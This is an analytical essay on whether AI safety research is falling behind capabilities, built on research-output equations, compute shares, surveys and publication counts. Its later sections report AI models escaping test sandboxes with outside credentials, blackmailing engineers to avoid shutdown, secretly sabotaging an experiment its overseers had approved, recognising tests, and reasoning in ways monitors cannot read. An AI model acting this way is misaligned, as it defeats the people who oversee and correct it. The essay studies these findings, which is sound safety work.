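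The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25% is the midpoint of that range. If the range is a lower bound, the comparison would support a share higher than 25%.

A more serious problem is that the two percentages measure different things. The safety share of a nuclear plant's capital costs goes to things like containment structures and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build. The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard on a working system, such as OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI is close to the nuclear figure on the work its monitors cover. Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for that work, which makes it about 17% of the total, and an overhead of 33% would bring it to 25%. A lab could match the nuclear figure this way without doing any safety research.

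The nuclear percentage also follows from the plant's design, which the builder works out after regulators decide what the plant must withstand. If concrete became cheaper, the percentage might fall while the plant stayed just as safe. AI has no comparable standard from which to derive a cost, partly because researchers don't yet know how to make very capable systems safe. The comparison shows that a dangerous industry can spend a large part of its money on safety and still build things, but it gives no reason to think that a quarter is the right share of compute for safety research.

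Anyone making a commitment would also have to specify what the 25% is a share of. For Dean and Larsen's imaginary company before the change, a quarter of R&D compute would be 17% of all its compute, a little over four times what non-capabilities R&D receives. A quarter of all its compute would be more than six times what non-capabilities R&D receives. If safeguard classifiers counted too, the company would already be at 8% and would have to roughly triple that share to reach 25%.

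A minimum for safety would not slow capabilities research much either. If the same company raised safety to a quarter of R&D without changing the R&D total, capabilities R&D would fall from 64% of its compute to 51%, compared with 19% under Dean and Larsen's example. The amount of compute used for capabilities R&D could then grow again as the company bought more chips. ptd acknowledges that the proposal is weak and says it looks like "a bad joke" next to plans that cap research compute below 20%. But ptd thinks its advantage is that companies might actually agree to it, which would set a precedent for stricter commitments later.

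## Getting from inputs to the pace of research

The claim that safety research is falling behind is about how much safety knowledge it produces. A promise to spend a third of R&D or a quarter of compute on safety would determine only the research inputs. Economists have studied how research inputs turn into output for decades, mostly to explain why economies grow, and we can use one of their equations to test how much a ratio of 300 to 1 can show.

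### The research equation

The equation is closely associated with Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who also estimated how much AI safety is worth paying for:

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge in a field, and dA/dt is what researchers add to it per year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly output responds to that number. At λ = 1, twice as many people produce twice as much. Below 1 they produce less than that, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
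- φ (phi) is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. It is positive if old results make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found most of the easy ones.
- θ (theta) covers everything else that affects a field's productivity, such as how quickly its experiments give answers.

If two fields differ only in L, the ratio of their outputs is the ratio of their headcounts raised to the power λ. If the headcount ratio is 300 to 1 and λ = 0.5, the output ratio is the square root of 300, or about 17 to 1.

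| λ | Output ratio if headcounts are 300 to 1 | Output ratio if headcounts are 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 72 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 17 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1/6 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The last row shows the sixth-root relationship implied by Aschenbrenner's guess about research done by AI systems. Nobody has measured λ for safety research, and it may differ from λ for capabilities research.

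The two fields surely differ in more than headcount. If capabilities researchers have ten times as much knowledge to build on and φ is 0.5, their advantage at λ = 0.5 grows from a factor of 17 to about 55. If φ is −0.5 instead, the same difference in knowledge shrinks their advantage to about 5.5.

The productivity term θ may matter even more. Safety researchers disagree about it, so agreeing on the headcount would not settle how much useful work the field produces. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Braun (2026) wished that the median safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and blamed job and funding incentives for the caution. A user called Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Interpretability organisations account for about a fifth of the technical FTEs in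 McAleese's table. Buck was glad, however, that the Alignment Research Center had tried its approach, which Aschenbrenner had thought unpromising.

### Why the ratio drops out of long-run growth

Over many years the stock of knowledge changes as well. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = θ·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, and growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

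g = λn / (1−φ)

The formula now contains only the growth rate of the number of researchers, not the number itself. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) states the same result for whole economies, where long-run growth is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

If λ and φ are both 0.5 and two fields each expand by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted for technical safety research, then knowledge in both grows by about 21% a year in the long run. This holds even if one field has 600 people and the other 180,000. The larger field's stock of knowledge is then 300 times as large as the smaller field's, or 17 times as large if φ is zero. But that proportion stops changing, so a constant headcount ratio of 300 to 1 doesn't mean that the smaller field is falling further behind.

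Growth can stay above its long-run rate for decades, though. Jones finds that US growth has been well above that rate for more than fifty years, partly because a rising proportion of people went into research. In the safety example, a small gap between the field's current and long-run growth rates would take roughly seven years to halve. The table of output ratios is therefore more relevant than the long-run formula for anyone who expects AGI within three years.

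The result also depends on φ being below 1. At φ = 1 the denominator disappears and growth depends directly on the number of researchers, so 300 times as many people would make knowledge grow 17, 72 or 300 times as fast, indefinitely. The simplest version of the ratio argument relies on an assumption like this.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

Many economic models have also assumed that research productivity is constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by splitting growth into the number of researchers and their productivity. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth, and permanently increasing their number would permanently raise the growth rate.

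Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Density has grown by around 35% a year for nearly half a century. The same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher has fallen by about 6.8% a year. If λ is 1, these numbers imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other fields. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so the growth produced by this research has fallen by a little under half.

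One measure of research effort divides R&D spending by the pay of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. An AI version would count compute as well as people, and would be harder to interpret because a company can quadruple its compute much faster than its research staff.

Suppose that in the early 1970s, 100 people tested chips for dangerous faults and 1,000 people designed them. If the number of testers had stayed the same as the number of designers grew, the ratio of designers to testers would have risen from 10 to 1 to 180 to 1, while chips kept improving at 35% a year. Design would have seemed to be getting further ahead of testing, even though most of the new designers were only making up for ideas becoming harder to find.

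Progress can continue even as ideas get harder to find. *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the Bloom paper to readers outside economics, makes this argument about growth. The pattern also may not hold for frontier AI, where part of each advance goes into the tools that researchers use for the next one. But the evidence from other fields is strong enough that a large or rising headcount can't be treated as a sign of fast progress.

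The chip example also leaves out how much testing a denser chip needs. With unchanged methods, 100 people would have been overwhelmed within a few years if every transistor needed its own test, but they might have managed for decades if one test covered a whole design.

### The condition for keeping pace

Safety research keeps pace if safety knowledge grows at least as fast as rising capability requires. If we know λ, φ and θ, a ratio of inputs gives some indication of how fast safety and capability knowledge grow, but not of how much new safety knowledge each advance in capability requires. That amount depends on the relative size of the safety and capability problems.

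Two invented cases show how much this matters. In both, λ = 0.5 and the fields are otherwise identical. An "advance" is an amount of research that takes the same effort in either field.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | 300 | 10 |
| Capability advances per safety advance | 17.3 | 3.2 |
| Safety advances that each capability advance requires | 1/20 | 1/2 |
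| Safety advances required for each one made | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Does safety keep pace? | yes | no |

In the first case, safety researchers are outnumbered 300 to 1 but still produce slightly more than they need to. This could happen if most capability advances made models faster or cheaper without adding new dangers, and if one good monitoring method worked on many models.

In the second case, most safety advocates would welcome the ratio, but the field still leaves more than a third of the required work undone every year. This could happen if each new ability, such as hacking or long-term planning, brought failures that existing methods missed. The LessWrong reader who called the two kinds of research asymmetric expected something closer to this case.

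The quantity in the third row of the table determines the result, but nobody has measured it. It probably also changes over time. A chatbot that only answers questions may need little new safety knowledge with each upgrade, while an agent that acts on its own may need a lot.

A field that started behind can also keep pace and still fall short. Safety knowledge might grow at the same rate as the requirement and remain at half of what is needed. Showing this would take evidence about how much is known now, which neither the ratio nor its growth provides.

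### Which side is growing faster?

Since the long-run formula depends on the growth of inputs, growth rates should be more informative than a ratio taken at one moment. The available ones measure quite different things:

| Input | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs, McAleese's fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Attendance at ICML, by the conference's own counts | 2021–2026 | 21% |
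| Safety spending, EA Crux Project's estimate | current rate | 35–50% |
| All staff at OpenAI | 2023–2026 | about 125% |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 300% |

The first two rows match partly by luck, because the ICML figure depends entirely on the jump in attendance in 2026. Still, the two rows give no sign that the worldwide headcount ratio is getting worse quickly.

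OpenAI's staff grew much faster, but many of the new employees sell or support its products. The last row shows that Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in a year. These figures come from Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan cites in the paper on safety compute. Gan calls this growth a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and spending is not the same as physical compute.

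Growth in a lab's total compute doesn't necessarily widen the gap between safety and other research inside the lab. If safety received a constant 6% of Anthropic's research compute, and research received a constant share of the total, then safety compute grew fourfold along with the total. Anthropic has published the safety share for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether it was constant. The gap is clearer for safety researchers outside the labs, whose compute has probably not quadrupled.

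Even reliable growth rates would not show how much safety knowledge is needed. Suppose capability grows by 30% a year and safety knowledge by 21%. If each 1% rise in capability requires 0.5% more safety knowledge, the requirement grows by about 15% a year, and safety knowledge more than keeps pace. If it requires 1% more, a field that started with exactly enough knowledge would, after ten years, have only about half of what it needed.

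### Why a lopsided ratio is still a warning

If safety needs rise in proportion to capability, or faster, as in the last of those cases, a growing ratio is a warning even if we don't know exactly how much safety research is needed. That assumption is plausible for systems that can do more and more without supervision. It gives weaker support to an argument from a single ratio, which doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

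Another reply is that hiring more researchers later can't make up for lost time. A low λ makes the 300 to 1 gap less alarming, but it also means that catching up requires many more people. Suppose that 300 people could finish a body of safety research in ten years. Ignoring what researchers learn along the way, finishing it in one year would take 30,000 people at λ = 0.5, and about 6,500 at λ = 0.75.

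Some work also takes a minimum amount of time, however many people do it. Training an experienced researcher takes years, and some faults appear only after a system has been in use for a while, as airlines learned over decades of flying. If much of safety research is like this, a small field now could lead to a serious shortage later, even if its yearly output looks adequate.

A small field may also leave whole questions unstudied, which an equation with a single stock of knowledge can't represent. *Expert Survey* (2025) divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. If McAleese's 600 technical FTEs were spread evenly, each area would have fewer than six. They aren't spread evenly, so some areas must have one or two people or none. A capabilities field of 100,000 people could put about 950 on each of 105 topics, and losing a few people from a topic would make little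 difference.

Empty areas matter only if work in them would have reduced risk. The 53 specialists who rated the areas for *Expert Survey* saw particular promise in tests for dangerous capabilities, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents. The project began from the observation that nobody was sure which directions would reduce risk most for a given effort. This uncertainty is a reason to want a larger field, because researchers in a field of 600 have to guess which areas to leave alone.

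### How much room a small field has

The same small numbers can also be read more hopefully. When λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, so a newcomer adds more in a small field. With headcounts at 300 to 1 and the fields otherwise equal, one more person adds about 17 times as much to safety output as to capabilities output at λ = 0.5, and about four times as much at λ = 0.75. This is the best mathematical support for the claim that safety is neglected, which is the mildest conclusion people draw from the ratio.

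Safety research can also grow more easily than capabilities research. Technical safety research could expand from 600 to 6,000 people by attracting about 5% of the world's 100,000 machine-learning researchers, whereas a tenfold expansion of capabilities research would require a million people. If the safety expansion took five years, the field would grow 58% a year. Its yearly output would rise by a factor of 3.2 at λ = 0.5 or 5.6 at λ = 0.75, before counting any benefit from accumulated knowledge.

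Both calculations assume that newcomers are about as good as the people already in the field, and that they have mentors, jobs and access to models. The DeepMind applicant who found a fixed number of openings lacked a job and access to models. A field with few researchers offers newcomers an opportunity only if somebody funds positions for them.

### Knowledge that crosses between the two sides

The analysis so far has assumed that each field builds only on its own knowledge, but much safety research depends on capabilities work. An interpretability researcher can't study how a model plans until someone has built a model that plans, and reinforcement learning from human feedback needed language models good enough to be worth correcting. Stronger models can also help write and run safety experiments.

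One can add this to the equation by multiplying safety output by C^χ, where C is the level of capability and χ (chi) is how much it helps. If capability grows at a rate c, the long-run growth of safety knowledge becomes:

g = (λn + χc) / (1−φ)

If λ and φ are both 0.5, the number of safety researchers grows 21% a year and capability grows 30% a year, then a χ of just 0.2 raises the growth of safety knowledge from 21% to 33% a year. Safety knowledge would then grow faster than capability, even though capabilities researchers vastly outnumber safety researchers.

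New models can also make old findings obsolete. In that case χ is negative, and a value of −0.2 lowers the growth rate to 9% a year. Work on a particular model's internal structure may lose its value when developers change the design, while a general method for testing agents may become more useful. The net effect isn't known, but a modest spillover in either direction matters more here than doubling or halving the figure of 300.

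Safety work can in turn speed up capabilities research, as training on human feedback did. A safety researcher whose methods make models more useful adds to both safety and capabilities knowledge, so hiring that person improves the headcount ratio but may also increase the amount of safety knowledge needed.

### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines several of these pieces in one model, with compute rather than people as the input. A single lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from an "Automated Coder", an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. These definitions come from a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

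At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%, a ratio of 10 to 1. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan took the length and the probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The other main assumptions are:

- Total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Stronger models also speed it up, tenfold by the end. Because of the square root and the growth in compute, halving the research share would delay the end by only about four months.
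- Half of the safety learning that takes place at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute. Studying models already in use is one example. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.
- Danger, or hazard, has two parts. One builds up for every month a model of a given capability is in use, and the other for every step up in capability, however slowly the lab takes it.
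- Safety knowledge reduces all later danger in the same proportion. At the 5% share, the lab learns enough to halve it about every eight months.
- The danger ends when the period does.

Gan then lets customers give up services worth about two months of their average use during the period, and gives the freed compute to safety. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every new capability arrives on the same date as before. What changes is when the lab spends the extra safety compute:

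| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under the plans in the last three rows, so better timing alone lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points. Knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger, because more of it is still to come. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when there is less of it and the models it runs are weaker. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%. In both versions, the plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard.

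In the third row, the ratio of capabilities to safety compute starts at about 2 to 1 and then returns to 10 to 1. A measurement late in the period would give the same 10 to 1 as at full speed, although the probability of catastrophe is 23 percentage points lower. A ratio measured on a single date doesn't reflect the knowledge that earlier spending produced.

The percentages depend heavily on judgement. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project. Gan says the results show what such judgements imply and are not estimates of the real risk. When Gan let the danger continue after the period ended, a plan with a constant safety share left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

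The advantage of starting early also comes partly from an assumption. In the baseline, safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so waiting for more chips brings no benefit. The advice to reduce safety's compute relative to customers' over time could reverse if improvements in AI models made safety research more than three times as productive over the period. People who expect stronger models to do most of the safety research may well expect an increase that large.

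Customers also aren't always the best source of the extra compute. Gan finds that capability research should give some up too if customers can't use the compute it frees at the end, or if research already takes a large enough share. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers. On those figures, Gan's rule implies cutting capability research.

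Spillovers also matter for this choice. Gan compared plans that a regulator would have to fix in advance. Not knowing whether safety work also advanced capability could raise the risk by about six percentage points compared with an informed choice. Not knowing how productive safety research was raised it very little across the values Gan tried.

### What AI researchers think

Without a measure of how much safety knowledge is needed, one can ask people who work on AI whether current efforts seem sufficient. In 2024, Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company ties. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority, and over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.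 The survey was the fourth in a series that began in 2016 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*).

The 72% figure is useful because most respondents aren't safety researchers, so they have little to gain from more money for the field. They also know how machine learning research is done. But people who want safety research to have a higher priority could hold almost any view of the gap. One respondent might want safety research to grow by a tenth and another by a hundredfold, and both would count towards the 72%. A respondent could even think that safety research was keeping pace and still want a margin for error.

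The people who answer these surveys may also be unrepresentative. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum thread about the 2023 round, objected that only 15% of those invited had replied and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation. If the 2024 round had the same response rate, and the people who didn't reply were half as likely to want more priority for safety, the true share who want it would be about 41%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes a large distortion less likely, though within each group, those who replied could still differ from those who didn't in how worried they are.

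Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, where Grace is lead researcher, received money from effective altruist funders, and that some researchers suspect this influenced how the survey framed its questions on existential risk. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered such risks a concern. The criticism applies more to the survey's question about extinction than to its question about priorities.

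Earlier surveys found similar views on priorities. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in Grace's 2016 survey. The paper's respondents were, on average, moderately familiar with safety research. Different definitions of safety may explain part of the rise, according to the paper.

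If the rise in the share of AI researchers who think safety deserves more priority is real, it is more relevant to whether safety research is lagging than any single percentage. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grew several-fold between 2016 and 2024. Since the share rose despite this growth, researchers' view of how much safety work is needed seems to have grown faster than the field. Concern has since extended to the speed of capabilities research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

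## Checking the ratio against what research has produced

Surveys show how researchers judge the gap, but a shortage of safety research should also show up in what the field produces. One can count the field's papers, or check whether newer models behave better and are easier to supervise. How the models behave matters more, because papers make systems safer only if someone uses them.

### Safety's share of AI papers

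The largest count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. The field has no authoritative journal, and the leading research repositories have no single category for it, so ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the definition is deliberately very broad. ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognise articles that fit the definition, then ran it on hundreds of millions of articles. The counts leave out articles published only in Chinese and include some false positives.

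| Years | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | – | just under 3% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. The last row is an inference from the newest data. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which 2.8% are on safety.

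Growth of 312% in five years is 33% a year, faster than any growth rate for technical safety staff based on McAleese's counts. Even so, safety's share of AI research stayed at about 2% because the rest of the field was also growing quickly.

The rise to almost 3% may not be real. In the 2018–2023 data, about 13,500 safety articles (30%) had American authors. The 2019–2024 data has fewer, even though American output grew by 66% over those years, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. Between the two editions, ETO improved its data on authors' employers and expanded its classification of research fields, so it probably counted articles differently.

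A share of 2–3% means 32 to 49 other AI papers for each safety paper, compared with about 165 machine-learning researchers for each technical safety researcher. ETO's broad definition of safety probably explains much of the difference, since it includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Roytburg and Miller would class as ethics. The other papers are also not all capabilities research, since a tenth of them apply AI to medicine. Safety's share of accepted papers at the largest machine-learning conferences was almost nothing in 2019 and has grown many times over since then.

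Safety articles are also cited more often, averaging 28 citations against 16 for AI articles in general. ETO warns against using its paper counts alone to decide which countries or organisations are "ahead" or "behind", and the same caution applies to comparing safety with capabilities.

### Finke's count at three labs

Most of these papers come from outside the frontier labs. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covers what three of the labs publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items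 had changed.

Anthropic's safety share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The numbers are small, with OpenAI's 59 posts coming to about six a year. If three of the six in a given year were about safety, a 90% confidence interval for the safety share would run from 15% to 85%. Fitting a curve through all the years narrows this range, but the companies' intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

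One reader noticed that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate site, the Alignment Science Blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that he would probably need to make a second version. The omission alone could produce a falling share. Suppose Anthropic wrote 10 safety posts and 10 others every year, and gradually shifted to publishing 6 of the safety posts on the other blog instead. The safety share on its main site would drop from 50% to 29% without any change in its research.

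Another commenter made a more damaging objection, that frontier labs rarely publish work that improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months. A lab might complete 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects each year. If it publishes all 10 safety projects and 20 of the others, safety is a third of its publications. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only 5 of the others, safety rises to two thirds, though it is still a tenth of the research. OpenAI's rising share could have come about this way. DeepMind's share is low partly because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models.

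Finke himself said his analysis accurately measured something with only a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know. He suggested that a later version use preprints, weighted by their number of authors. That would stop a short post from counting as much as a year-long project, but it would still miss research that the labs keep secret. Anthropic's compute figures cover only one week, but they are better evidence of how a lab divides its effort than five years of blog titles.

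### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

Tests of the models themselves partly avoid this problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one new model: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, which organisations have to apply for. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the same model had become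 better at finding software vulnerabilities.

This is a twelvefold improvement in a model that had also become more capable. If safety research were simply falling behind, we would expect the opposite. Most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2, since the earlier Opus 5.5 had already scored 3.3%.

The main doubt is whether the model behaves as well when it doesn't think it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness in transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. This awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The UK's AI Security Institute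 reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in a separate test it ran, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

As a rough calculation, if the model never misuses outside files when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, then its misuse rate in the others is 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it suspects one in 96% of them, the rate in the others is 78%. The assumption is extreme, and the 43% and 96% come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate of what the model would do outside a test. But the improvement could be nearly all real or mostly an effect of the model recognising tests, and the 3.1% alone isn't enough to tell which.

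Anthropic's overall risk rating didn't improve along with the sandbox result. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In November the company also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating rose because Anthropic learned something about its models, which may not have got any worse.

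### Training that carries over to new situations

Another encouraging result concerns *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions of its own accord. In tests using fictional scenarios, which Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

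| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row matters most because its examples are least like the test. The AI in them only gives advice, whereas in the test it faces the dilemma itself and can act. The model trained on them also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on fictional stories about good AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

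Training directly on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test worked less well than that test alone made it appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

These results came from improving the examples rather than adding more. The advice examples worked as well as the longer set with about 1/28 as much text. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In the research equation, this is a gain in productivity, θ, which a headcount doesn't measure. A larger team might still have found the method sooner.

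The original failure is also a small example of safety training lagging behind a new ability. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from science fiction when it worked as an agent. Anthropic found the gap in the spring of 2025 and began using the improved methods about half a year later, in Claude Opus 4.5 and the models after it.

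Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team sounded less confident. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues ran into the same problem at first. They showed that training can carry over to new situations, but on models that were already old by May 2026. Lindsey was judging more generally, after a summer in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems.

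New failures have appeared as well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for misbehaviour that older tests didn't cover. In one scenario, an AI agent at a lab objects to an experiment that its human colleagues have decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and did so secretly in 11, for example by overwriting the data the experiment depended on with zeros. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

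These figures can't show whether models in general got better or worse. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one using particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers can't guarantee that their agents will behave, so they also use monitors to catch misbehavior. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how this kind of oversight might erode. While testing frontier models before release, AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,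 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The labs have seen the same thing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will miss any plan the agent doesn't write down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

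This is the best evidence in 2026 that safety research is falling behind, at least in one area. A method that worked on earlier models is becoming less useful because the models have improved, so researchers need a new one just to supervise models as well as before. Unusually, AISI published its expectations before it collected the results. Still, the evidence shows that the task is getting harder, not that researchers are failing at it. Anthropic's team has shifted towards *white-box* monitoring, which reads a model's internal activity directly. If that works well enough, developers may be able to supervise models whose written reasoning contains little useful information.

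### Can anyone trace these results to staff, money or compute?

The fall from 39% to 3.1% can't yet be linked to resources, because that would require knowing how many people worked on the problem before and after, and how much compute they used. Anthropic's compute figures cover a single week, which gives only one data point on inputs, and the sandbox test gives results for only a few models.

Several explanations fit the fall equally well. Anthropic may have moved more people or chips to the problem after its models broke into real systems that summer. The same people may have found a better method, as they did with the advice examples, or the newer model may be better at recognizing when it is being tested. Only the first explanation would be evidence that adding people or chips improves results.

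The worldwide ratio can't explain the results either. Nobody has measured a large change in it during 2026, yet the results went in opposite directions, as one test improved twelvefold and monitoring became harder.

Some researchers have greatly changed their views without any such change in inputs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, despite receiving less effort than he had hoped. But Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working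 "on easy mode", since models aren't yet really superhuman.

Greenblatt also thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, money and staff matter a lot, and a lopsided ratio is a serious problem. Researchers could in principle measure how large this effect is.

### What a proper test would need

A simple version could look like this:

F(t) = a − b·ln I(t−k) + c·C(t)

- F is the percentage of cases in which new models fail a fixed set of safety tests.
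- I is all the safety effort up to that time, in researcher-years or compute.
- k is the delay before effort affects results.
- C is how capable the models are.
- a is a constant, b shows how much safety effort reduces failures, and c shows how much greater capability increases them.

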